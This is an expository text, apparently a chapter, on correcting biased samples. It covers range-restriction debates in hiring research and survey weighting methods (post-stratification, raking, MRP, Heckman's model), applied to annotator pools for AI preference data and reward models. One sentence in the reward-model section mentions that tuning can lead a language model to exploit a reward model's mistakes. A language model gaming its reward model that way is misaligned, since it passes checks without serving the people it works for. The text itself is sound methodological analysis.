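The largest recent argument about range restriction is over which standard deviations to use in the formula. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well different hiring methods predict job performance, with corrections for range restriction and for unreliable performance ratings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of the range restriction corrections were far too large in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022).

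Their argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees, whom the company usually hired on some other basis. Only predictive studies measure how widely scores vary among applicants. Researchers who combined many studies therefore took the average ratio S/s from a few predictive studies and applied it to all of them. Yet in the seven collections for which Sackett and colleagues give figures, between 74% and 98% of the studies were concurrent.

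Indirect selection narrows the spread of test scores much less than direct selection. If a company hires the top 30% of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired is 0.52 of its value among applicants. If it hires the top 30% on another measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, the ratio is 0.90. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of different selection methods with a correlation much above 0.5, so they expect little restriction in most concurrent studies.

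Research on cognitive ability tests shows how much the corrected correlation depends on the ratio. Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.51 came from an earlier analysis by Hunter of a US government test that employers had not used in hiring. The raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The last step assumed that the standard deviation of test scores among employees was 0.67 times that among applicants. For indirect selection to narrow scores that much, employers would have had to hire the top 5% of applicants on another measure that correlated 0.8 with the test. In 264 later studies of the same test, the ratio was 0.94.

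Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction when they had no trustworthy ratio, because they considered a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. The table compares some of the results. Part of the change comes from newer studies.

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
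| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (2023), Oh, Le and Roth disputed the premises, arguing that the correlation between a test and the real basis for hiring could plausibly be as high as 0.9, that companies often hire 30% of applicants or fewer, and that Sackett's team had understated the effect of restriction by using Case IV. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favor correction whenever researchers have the information for it, but consider such strong restriction uncommon.

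In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza, and Le (2023) noted that earlier reviews had found similar raw correlations in predictive and concurrent studies, which would be surprising if the range of scores were much narrower in one type than in the other. They would rather estimate the missing spread from national data on applicants, adjusted downward, than assume no restriction. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, pointed out that people tend to end up in jobs that match their abilities, so employees can be similar in ability even where nobody tested them. By contrast, Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, called any use of corrected validities in hiring "a dubious practice".

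Later evidence mostly favors smaller corrections. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. Correcting for unreliable ratings in all the studies and for range restriction in the predictive ones raised the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance from 0.16 to only 0.22. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) traced part of the overcorrection to researchers who used national figures for the spread of ability instead of recent figures for local applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing* (Fine, 2025) compared the same assessment in about 2,900 existing members of a group and about 2,900 unselected applicants, drawn from the customers of two large financial institutions.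 It found no significant difference between the correlations, so a correction would probably have made the estimate worse.

The two sides in this dispute disagree about how people entered the samples and how varied the wider group was, not about Thorndike's mathematics. Developers publish little about either for their annotators. A ratio from one vendor's pool may be wrong for another's, just as a ratio from predictive studies was wrong for concurrent ones. Kulikowski's point also applies to annotation. People choose whether to sign up for the work, so a pool can be narrow in ways that no hiring rule explains.

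Indirect selection can also move a pool's average a long way while barely changing its spread, which matters more for preference data than for hiring tests. Suppose a developer hires only from the most educated tenth of the population, and education has a correlation of −0.3 with right-wing ideology. The standard deviation of ideology in the pool falls by just 4%, so Thorndike's direct formula would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to 0.21. But the average annotator is about half a standard deviation further left than the public, or 1.3 points on the scale in the earlier example. With a slope of 0.04, this shift alone would make the pool's average preference wrong by five percentage points, an error that a developer who checked only for range restriction would miss.

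### Possible uses with preference data

The papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and HelpSteer3 do not apply Thorndike's formula to their reward models, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so. A developer might want to correct at least three correlations in preference data.

The formula is best suited to correlations between a trait and a preference, as in the ideology example, where it is most useful for comparing pools. Suppose the correlation between ideology and a preference is 0.20 in one dataset and 0.27 in another. If the standard deviation of ideology is 1.6 in the first pool and 2.2 in the second, correcting both correlations to the population's standard deviation of 2.4 gives 0.29 each time. Ideology may have the same relationship to the preference in both pools, and a researcher who compared only the raw correlations could mistake a difference in recruitment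 for a difference in that relationship.

Agreement between annotators is a less suitable case. Researchers sometimes measure it as the correlation between two people's ratings of the same responses, which depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If all the responses come from one good model, they may be so similar that small differences in taste dominate the ratings. If the error variance is the same in both sets, the agreement for a more varied set of responses would be 1 − (s²/S²) × (1 − r), where r is the agreement in the narrower set, and s and S are the standard deviations of the ratings in the narrower and wider sets. An agreement of 0.50 would become 0.78 if the standard deviation were 1.5 times as large.

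However, that result concerns a broader set of responses, not a broader set of people. A more varied pool of annotators would probably disagree more, but the formula assumes the amount of disagreement stays the same. It could therefore predict higher agreement when a developer should expect less. The formula also doesn't work for the percentages of matching choices that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, because those are not correlations.

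Research on ratings also uses "restriction of range" to mean an annotator's habit of using only part of a scale, such as giving every response 6, 7 or 8 out of 10. This habit can also weaken correlations, but Thorndike's formula does not correct for it, because it comes from how people answer, not from who is missing.

The third candidate is the correlation between a reward model's scores and human ratings, which developers can use to check the reward model. This case is closest to the original hiring problem. Suppose a language model writes many responses, and the developer shows annotators only those that the reward model scored highest. This is direct selection on the score, and S is known because the developer also has the scores of the rejected responses. If the scores of the selected responses have half the standard deviation of the full set, a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings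 becomes 0.53 after correction. The raw figure may therefore considerably understate how well the reward model separates good responses from bad ones.

Even this use depends on a straight-line relation between scores and ratings. The relation may not hold at very high scores, because tuning can lead a language model to produce responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The ratings also still come from the same annotators. If they share a taste for confident answers that the public dislikes, a reward model that has learned this taste will correlate highly with their ratings, and correcting for the range of responses will raise the correlation further.

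## Weighting annotators to match a population

To estimate what share of a population would prefer one response to another, survey researchers change how much each person's answer counts. Range restriction corrections don't estimate this share.

Suppose two groups of people compare the same pair of responses. Members of group A prefer response 1 with probability 0.9, and members of group B with probability 0.3. Group A makes up 80% of the annotator pool but only half of the target population. In the pool, response 1 wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the choices, so a reward model that fits those choices gives it a lead of log(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27. In the target population, it would win 60% of the choices, for a lead of only 0.41.

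### Post-stratification

To post-stratify, a researcher sorts the annotators into cells, looks up each cell's share of the population, and gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the pool

Group A's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and group B's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each annotator in group B counts as much as four in group A. In a pool of 1,000, 720 of the 800 annotators in group A choose response 1, which counts as 450 choices after weighting. In group B, 60 of the 200 choose it, which counts as 150. The weighted total is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

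Most corrections use several characteristics at once, with a cell for each combination of categories. The number of cells is therefore the product of the numbers of categories, as explained in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025), a guide for pollsters. Two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and 50 states make 1,600 cells. The researcher needs the population share of every cell, not just the total numbers of women, people over 55 and people with degrees. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) took its population figures for New York City from a government survey of about 2,000 residents. That was enough to estimate the share of black women, but not the share of married white women aged 30 to 45 who had not finished high school.

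Post-stratification assumes that selection is ignorable, meaning that within each group used for weighting, whether someone becomes an annotator is unrelated to their preferences. If annotators from an underrepresented group differ from the rest of that group in some unrecorded way that affects their preferences, weighting gives their answers more influence without correcting this bias.

Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 people. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Sarig and colleagues calculate with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

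effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers. In this example they are related, because group B has both a larger weight and different tastes, and weighting loses less precision than the formula suggests. The standard error of the weighted share is 1.7 percentage points, rather than the 1.9 that a sample of 640 would give. The unweighted share has a smaller standard error, 1.1 points, but it is 18 points too high. If the developer can find enough people in group B, hiring 500 annotators from each group is better, with no bias and a standard error of 1.2 points.

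### Averaging choices or averaging scores

A developer can apply the weights during training by multiplying the loss on each comparison by its annotator's weight. For this pair, the total loss is then proportional to −0.60 × log p − 0.40 × log(1 − p), where p is the reward model's probability that an annotator chooses response 1. The loss is smallest when p is 0.60, so the two responses' scores end up 0.41 points apart.

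The developer could instead train a separate reward model on each group's choices and average the scores. Group A's model gives response 1 a lead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and group B's gives it a lead of log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. With equal groups, the average lead is 0.675, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.66. This is higher than 0.60, the average of the two groups' probabilities, because the formula is curved. Raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.90 requires increasing the lead by 0.81, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 requires an increase of only 0.41.

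Weighting the loss estimates how often a randomly chosen member of the population would pick response 1. Averaging the scores instead estimates the mean of people's score gaps, which gives more influence to groups whose choices are lopsided. That might be desirable if people who choose 90 to 10 care more about the result than people who choose 60 to 40, but choices alone aren't enough to tell whether they do.

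The methods can even favor different responses. Suppose each member of 60% of a population chooses response 1 with a probability of 0.85, and each member of the other 40% chooses it with a probability of 0.02. Response 1 gets 52% of the choices, but the average score gap is 0.52 points in favor of response 2.

In the main example both methods favor response 1, but tuning enlarges the difference between the methods. If β, which sets how strongly tuning pushes towards high scores, is 3, the unweighted scores multiply the odds of response 1 by 45, the averaged scores by 7.6 and the weighted loss by 3.4. No one in either group chooses response 1 with probability 0.60 or 0.66, and both methods make response 1 more common even though group B picks response 2 in 70% of its choices.

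### When weights add more noise than they remove bias

Weighting helps a great deal when groups differ by 60 points. If they differ by only four, with 62% of group A and 58% of group B preferring response 1, the unweighted pool is wrong by 1.2 points on average. With 1,000 annotators, the typical total error from bias and chance is just under two points with or without weights. With 40 annotators, it is 7.8 points without weights and 9.7 with them.

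Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, found a similar loss of precision in real surveys. They analyzed 92 experiments on American political attitudes, run through the polling company YouGov, in which people saw different versions of a text or advertisement. YouGov's weights, which ran from near 0 to about 8, raised the standard errors by 32% on average, as much as discarding about 43% of the respondents would have. Weighting reduced the number of statistically significant effects from 65 to 52 but did not detectably change the estimates.

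This result doesn't transfer directly to annotator pools. YouGov's samples were already broadly representative, and Miratrix and colleagues call conclusions about a population "rather tenuous" when they come from convenience samples, such as Mechanical Turk workers. They also measured the effects of texts, not average opinions. Weights change an estimated effect only if the effect differs between groups, but they can change an average whenever the groups' opinions differ. The experiments do show a risk of applying one set of weights to a whole dataset. On pairs where the groups agree, such as two ways of fixing a spreadsheet, the weights add noise without removing any bias.

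The noise is worst when a cell has very few people. *Prevalence and Trend Estimation from Observational Data with Highly Variable Post-Stratification Weights* (Vandendijck, Faes and Hens, 2016) describes an online flu survey of 4,551 volunteers in Belgium. Weighting them to match the population in 18 age groups produced weights from 0.46 to 35.70. In Anthropic's larger annotator group from 2022, post-stratifying only on whether people were 65 or over would give each of the two older respondents a weight of 12.6 and reduce the effective sample size from 115 to 34.

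A common remedy is trimming, in which the researcher caps the weights at a chosen maximum and scales up the others so that the total stays the same. With a maximum of 1.5 in the two-group example, group B's weight falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and group A's rises from 0.625 to 0.875. The effective sample size rises from 640 to 941, but the estimate moves from 60% to 72%, most of the way back to the uncorrected 78%. The added bias outweighs the gain in precision here, but it would not if the groups differed by only four points. Vandendijck and colleagues note that researchers mostly choose the maximum ad hoc, although some systematic methods exist. Another option is to merge small cells with their neighbors, for example by treating everyone over 55 as one group, which assumes that the merged groups have similar preferences.

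Post-stratification fails when a cell has members in the population but none in the pool, as Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021) point out in *kpop*. The formula would divide by zero. None of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or over, so no weights could have made them represent people that age. The developer can merge the empty cell with another, recruit people to fill it, or use a model to predict what its members would have chosen.

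### Raking

Raking needs less information about the population because it uses only the totals for each characteristic separately. The researcher adjusts the weights so that the annotators match the population on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until they match on all of them at once.

Suppose the developer also knows that half of the population is under 45, but not what share of each group is under 45. Of the 1,000 annotators in the pool, 700 are under 45, most of them in group A. The table shows the weighted number of annotators in each cell as raking proceeds.

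| Step | A, under 45 | A, 45 or over | B, under 45 | B, 45 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Match group totals | 375 | 125 | 250 | 250 |
| Match age totals | 300 | 167 | 200 | 333 |
| Match group totals again | 321 | 179 | 188 | 313 |
| Final result | 317 | 183 | 183 | 317 |

The final weights match both totals but keep the pool's relation between age and group. In the pool, the odds of being under 45 are three times as high in group A as in group B, and raking does not change this ratio. If age and group are unrelated in the population, each cell should have 250 people.

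This error matters only if age affects preferences differently in the two groups. Suppose group A prefers response 1 with a probability of 0.9 at any age, while in group B the probability is 0.5 for people under 45 and 0.1 for older people. With 250 people in each cell, the average is 60%. The raked weights give 57% because they overweight older members of group B. If age had shifted both groups' preferences by the same number of percentage points, the raked average would have been correct.

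Hartman and colleagues report that many pollsters did not weight by education before the 2016 US presidential election. Those who did often still had too few white Midwesterners with little education, because they had not weighted for that combination of region, race and education. Hartman and colleagues' method, kpop, is designed to find weights that also match the population on many combinations and nonlinear functions of the variables, without the researcher having to list them.

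Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to study one subgroup, such as young adults, because the mix of people within it may not match the same subgroup in the population. Raking can also produce extreme weights, so researchers often trim these weights too.

### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

When there are many cells and few people in each, survey researchers often use multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). Instead of weighting the answers directly, they predict them with a model:

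1. Divide the population into cells and find each cell's share of the population.
2. Fit a regression to the annotators' choices. For one pair, the log odds of choosing response 1 might be a baseline plus an effect for the annotator's group, an effect for age and an effect for education.
3. Use the regression to predict the share that prefers response 1 in every cell, including cells with no annotators.
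4. Average these predictions, weighting each by the cell's share of the population.

MRP therefore needs the same full population table as post-stratification, but far fewer annotators per cell. The multilevel regression assumes that the effects within a characteristic, such as those of the 50 states, follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width from the data. An effect estimated from few people moves towards the middle of the curve. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate combines a group's own data with data from the other groups.

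In the simplest case, the estimate for a cell is:

estimate = [(n/σ²) × m + (1/τ²) × M] / [(n/σ²) + (1/τ²)]

Here m is the average answer of the n people in the cell, and M is the average across similar cells. σ² is the variance of individual answers, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between cells. Suppose group B's cells average 0.30, with τ = 0.10 and σ² = 0.21. If three of the four annotators in one cell prefer response 1, their raw average is 0.75, but the estimate is 0.37. If the cell had 100 annotators with the same average, the estimate would be 0.67. The regressions in MRP have no formula this simple, but they behave the same way.

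Vandendijck and colleagues show that partial pooling lies between ignoring the weights and using them in full. If the model finds no variation between cells, all cells get the same estimate and the result is the unweighted average. If it allows unlimited variation, each cell keeps its raw average and the result is ordinary post-stratification. Trimming is also a compromise, but the researcher has to choose how much to trim, while MRP estimates how much to pool from how much the cells differ. So an MRP model would adjust strongly for group on a welfare question and hardly at all on a spreadsheet question, if it had enough data to detect the difference.

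The best-known success of MRP is a poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, used answers from 345,858 people, of whom 93% were men and 65% were under 30. The raw answers implied a landslide for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left about two respondents per cell on average. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 1.8 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, a rare group among Xbox players, they estimated Obama's support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

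An AI developer would find this success hard to repeat. Women made up only 7% of the Xbox sample, but that was still about 24,000 people, several times the size of the largest annotator pools. The model also included party and previous vote, which predict a person's next vote far better than age or sex does. In a follow-up, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) compared estimates adjusted only for demographics with estimates that also took party into account. They found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, not from changes of opinion, and that adjusting for demographics alone had not removed it. For most preferences between chatbot responses, nobody knows which characteristic would be as predictive as party is for votes. Developers also have no election result to check their estimates against.

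### Incomplete population tables

The characteristics that best predict opinions are often missing from the census. The Xbox researchers needed a population table that included party, so they took it from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. That table did not reflect the next four years of change in the electorate. Other researchers construct the missing table, either by assuming that the characteristics are independent or by taking the relation between them from a survey and raking it to match the known totals.

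Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes calculating the full range of answers that the known totals allow. In the two-group example, the developer knows that half of the population is in group A and half is under 45. At one extreme, everyone under 45 belongs to group B. Response 1 then wins 90% of group A's choices and 50% of group B's, for an average of 70%. At the other extreme, everyone under 45 belongs to group A. Response 1 then wins only 10% of group B's choices, and the average is 50%. The developer can therefore be sure only that the average lies between 50% and 70%, and that response 1's lead is between 0 and 0.85 points. Assuming independence gives 60% and raking gives 57%, both inside the range.

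With more characteristics, Marbach finds the two ends of the range by linear programming, a standard method for making a sum as small or as large as possible under constraints. Here, the cells' shares cannot be negative and must add up to the known totals. A researcher can add other constraints, such as that no one under ten has a doctorate. The range does not include sampling error, so Marbach accounts for it by repeating the calculation for many plausible versions of the regression.

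Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums. The census gave the combined distribution of age, sex and education in each canton, but party support was available only as a total. In three of the four votes, every estimate within the bounds was closer to the actual results, averaged across cantons, than the estimate from ordinary MRP using only the census table. Adding a strong predictor such as party was therefore worth the uncertainty about how it related to the other characteristics. But the model assumed that party had the same effect at every age and level of education. When Marbach allowed the effects to vary, the bounds became much wider, as they do in the two-group example when age matters only in group B. A developer who expects the groups to differ in this way should look for a better population table rather than rely on a single estimate from the totals.

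### The weights that MRP implies

With post-stratification or raking, a researcher can check how much each person counts, but MRP normally produces only the final estimate. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) recover weights from MRP by calculating how much the estimate would change if one person's answer changed slightly. They multiply that rate of change by the sample size, so that someone with average influence has a weight of about 1.

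One of their examples is a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, 46% of whom had kept their surname. Adjusting the sample to match the US population lowered this estimate to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. Some of the raking weights were above 30, which helps explain why the raked estimate had a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for MRP. But raking roughly matched the population's share of recently married women with advanced degrees, even though it wasn't set up to match that combination, and MRP did not. Adding the combination to the MRP model fixed most of the imbalance and hardly changed the estimate.

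Many of the MRP weights were negative, which is a sign that the model is extrapolating beyond the annotators in the pool. Post-stratification weights cannot be negative. A straight-line model of age shows how negative weights can arise. If the average age is 30 in the pool and 48 in the population, and the standard deviation in the pool is 8, a 20-year-old annotator has a weight of about −1.8. If that person switched to response 1, the line would rise at its young end and fall at its old end, where most of the population is, so the estimated support for response 1 would drop.

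These weights describe MRP only near the answers that people gave. Giordano and colleagues tested whether the weights also predicted the effect of larger changes. They did for the surname survey but did poorly for a survey on same-sex marriage, and the researchers do not yet know why. A developer also can't copy the weights directly into a reward model's training loss. They depend on the answers to one question, so each pair of responses would need its own set, and a negative weight would reward the model for predicting a choice wrongly. It would make more sense to use MRP to estimate the population's split on each pair and train the reward model to predict those percentages.

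### Complications in preference data

Annotators make unequal numbers of comparisons, so applying an annotator's weight to each of their comparisons can misrepresent the population. Suppose the 800 annotators in group A make 10 comparisons each and the 200 in group B make 40. Both groups then supply 8,000 comparisons, and the dataset already matches the population. If the developer multiplied each comparison by its annotator's weight of 0.625 or 2.5, group B would have 80% of the influence, and the estimate for the example pair would fall from 60% to 42%. To avoid this, the developer can divide each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons that person made. The developer should also calculate the effective sample size over annotators rather than comparisons, because 40 choices by one person provide less information about group B than one choice each by 40 people.

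Another difference is that annotators often write their own prompts, so weighting a person also weights the subjects that person asks about. If 20% of group A's prompts and 60% of group B's are about health, health makes up 28% of the unweighted prompts and 40% of the weighted ones. This is right if the data should reflect what the population would ask as well as what it would prefer. If the developer wants to change only whose preferences count, it has to set the mix of subjects separately, for example by weighting the groups to equal shares within each subject. A census doesn't record what people ask chatbots, so the target mix of subjects would have to come from the product's own records or the developer's decision.

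Differences in topic can also hide disagreement between groups. If the two groups write about different topics, few pairs have judgments from both, so we can't tell from the data whether the groups would disagree about the same pair. Giving both groups some shared prompts as well as their own would help separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

The greatest difficulty is that giving an annotator's comparisons more weight can also change a reward model's scores on prompts they never saw, depending on which prompts the model treats as similar. Group B's views on health advice might influence the scores for legal advice, where group B could have quite different preferences. A poll result, by contrast, is an average, so a pollster can work out the effect of doubling someone's weight with simple arithmetic.

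Weights can also have too little effect. The example assumes that 1,000 people judge the same pair, but many pairs in real datasets get only one judgment. A large enough reward model could learn to predict each of those judgments almost perfectly, and changing the weights would then barely change its loss. The weights matter when the model has to compromise between conflicting judgments, either on the same pair or on pairs it treats alike. How often this happens depends on the model's size, how long it is trained and how much the annotators' prompts overlap.

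Survey researchers met a simpler version of this problem when they moved from averages to regressions. Gelman writes that it is unclear how to use weights for anything much more complicated than an average or a ratio. In his example from surveys of New Yorkers in 1999 and 2001, comparing weighted averages gave an estimated rise of 3.4 percentage points in the share of adults in good health. A regression that included the characteristics used to compute the weights gave an estimate of 6.6 points. Both are standard corrections, and a regression of this kind has perhaps a dozen parameters, while a reward model has billions. A developer who weights the training loss would therefore need to check the resulting scores against the choices of a representative sample.

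## Selection on characteristics nobody measured

Weighting assumes that the annotators in a cell have the same preferences as everyone else in it. Suppose a cell consists of women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and 30% of them are technology enthusiasts. Enthusiasts prefer the longer of two answers with probability 0.7, and the others prefer it with probability 0.4. Enthusiasts are also more eager to try annotation work and make up 80% of the cell's annotators, but the developer has never asked anyone about enthusiasm.

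In the pool, the long answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64% of the choices. In the population, it would win 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49%. Demographic weights leave the 64% unchanged, because every annotator in the cell gets the same weight. A reward model that fits these choices scores the long answer 0.58 points higher, although the population is almost evenly split. If β is 3, tuning then multiplies the odds of the long answer by 5.6. Hiring more annotators through the same channel would make the developer more confident in the 64% figure without bringing it closer to 49%.

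### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman published the best-known correction for hidden selection in 1979. Economists had run into the problem in studies of wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) adapts Heckman's model to neural networks. The model has two equations, which are easiest to follow if annotators rate how much better they find the long answer, from −3 to 3.

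The selection equation describes who takes part:

a person takes part if a(w) + u > 0

Here w stands for recorded influences on taking part, such as age and the pay on offer, and a(w) is their combined effect. Everything unrecorded, including enthusiasm, goes into u. The outcome equation describes the rating, which the developer sees only if the person takes part:

y = f(x) + e

The function f(x) is the average rating among all people with characteristics x, and e is how far one person departs from that average. Enthusiasm raises both u and e, so the two errors are correlated. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint bell curve, with correlation ρ. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of σ, the average rating among people who take part is:

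f(x) + ρ × σ × λ

The last term is the correction. In it, λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of u among those who take part. Participants are more unusual when fewer people take part, so λ rises from zero if everyone does to 0.80 if half do, 1.75 if a tenth do and 2.06 if a twentieth do.

To estimate the model, a researcher first uses data on everyone invited to predict participation from w, and calculates λ for each participant. The researcher then regresses the ratings on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f(x).

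This works reliably only if something changes λ without changing f(x). Suppose the developer offers $10 to 1,000 randomly chosen people in the cell and $50 to another 1,000. A tenth accept the low offer and half accept the high one. The average rating is 1.08 among those who accept $10 and 0.60 among those who accept $50. Because the offers were random, the two groups of 1,000 have the same true average, so the gap of 0.48 must come from the gap of 0.96 in λ. ρσ is therefore about 0.50, and the average for the whole cell is 0.60 − 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.20. The ordinary average of all 600 ratings would be 0.68.

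With only the $50 offer, the developer would have a single average of 0.60. The cell's true average could be 0.60 with no hidden selection, or 0.20 with a ρσ of 0.50. Comparing age groups with different participation rates wouldn't show which is right, since age may affect the ratings too. The developer could then distinguish the two explanations only by relying on the assumed shape of the bell curve. The corrected average is also less precise. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, its standard error is about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary average.

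Howe tested the model on simulated data in which the two errors had a correlation of 0.9. Each method produced intervals that should have contained 90% of new observations. In the regions with the least data, the intervals contained 64% with no correction, 43% with weights based on the exact probability of selection, and 89% with Heckman's correction. Without a variable that affected only selection, the corrected intervals contained 40%.

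The weights did worse than no correction because they gave the most influence to the most unusual people, and the same could happen with annotators. A 75-year-old on Mechanical Turk is probably less typical of 75-year-olds than a 30-year-old there is of 30-year-olds. Weighting by age would give the 75-year-old more influence.

### Pay offers and records of refusals

*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) recommends that survey researchers create the necessary variable themselves by randomly varying something that affects whether people respond. A developer could vary the pay offer, the number of reminders or the wording of the invitation.

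The variation has to be large. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of academics in which randomized incentives and reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%, but λ fell only from 2.44 to 2.11. To estimate the average for everyone, where λ is zero, the researchers would have to extrapolate about six times the gap in λ between their two groups.

Pay must also not affect the answers themselves, but better-paid annotators might read more carefully. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) provides some reassuring evidence from a different task, in which annotators checked labels suggested by an AI system. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well annotators did. A developer could also offer different rates and then raise everyone to the highest rate after they accept, so that all annotators are paid the same during the work.

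To estimate the selection equation, a developer needs a record of everyone invited, including those who declined, with the offer each person received and any characteristics the equation will include. Typical preference datasets lack these records. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers usually see only the prompts, the responses and a label for the preferred response. Developers and their vendors could keep records of invitations, but these would cover only people in the sampling frame. By varying pay on Mechanical Turk, a developer could learn how members who accept a task differ from the membership as a whole, but not how members differ from people who have never joined. To learn that, the developer would have to invite people from outside the platform, for instance by writing to random addresses.

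### A test against official records

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested several corrections on a survey where they knew the right answers. In 2020, Norway's national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work during the pandemic. It randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people offered no prize and 51.6% among those with the best chance of winning. Official records showed the employment and earnings of everyone invited, including those who didn't take part.

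The randomized prizes revealed hidden selection even without those records. Among participants who had no chance of a prize, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% of those with the best chances. If taking part had nothing to do with people's circumstances, the two figures would have been about equal. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling usually widened such gaps. The test doesn't assume normal distributions, and a developer could run it by randomizing the pay offered to annotators and comparing the choices of those who accepted different amounts.

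Correcting the bias proved much harder than detecting it. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job, but Heckman's model estimated 83%. Larger prizes had attracted more people with jobs, so the model implied that those who still declined were even more likely to have one. Dutz and colleagues think that some non-participants saw the invitation and found the prize too small for their time, while others never saw it. People who answered only after a late reminder were less likely to have jobs, which suggests the same of those who never noticed the survey. A model that included both kinds of non-participants came closer to the true figure.

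Annotation probably has the same two groups. Some people know about the work and think it pays too little, and many more have never heard of it. Varying the pay gives information only about the first group.

Records of repeated invitations are another source of information and require no randomization. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, studied a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Among people who replied to the first invitation, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who replied only to a later one. Official turnout was 66.4%, which implies that 42.4% of those who never replied had voted.

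Li and colleagues assume that voting changes the odds of replying by the same factor at the first and second invitations. In the simplest case, this leaves four unknowns: turnout, that factor, and non-voters' reply rate at each invitation. The researcher can solve for these using four counts, the numbers of voters and non-voters who replied at each invitation. The resulting estimates were very close to official turnout. However, the researcher cannot confirm the assumption from the data, and it would fail if many people always reply to the first invitation whatever their views.

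### How a tiny correlation produces a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample average, however the sample came about:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The ρ here, which is different from Heckman's, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the sample includes that person (1 if so, 0 if not). The error of a sample average equals the covariance of these two variables divided by the sampled fraction n/N, and rewriting the covariance as a correlation gives the formula.

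If the cell in the enthusiast example has 10 million people and the pool includes 1,000 of them, the square root is about 100 and σ is 0.5. The error of 0.15 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.003. Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large election survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400.

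Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, applied the formula to three online surveys of how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, taking official vaccination counts as the truth. The table shows how much each survey overestimated uptake in mid-May 2021. The last column divides the variance of the answers, about 0.25, by the squared error.

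| Survey | Respondents | Error (percentage points) | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 140 |

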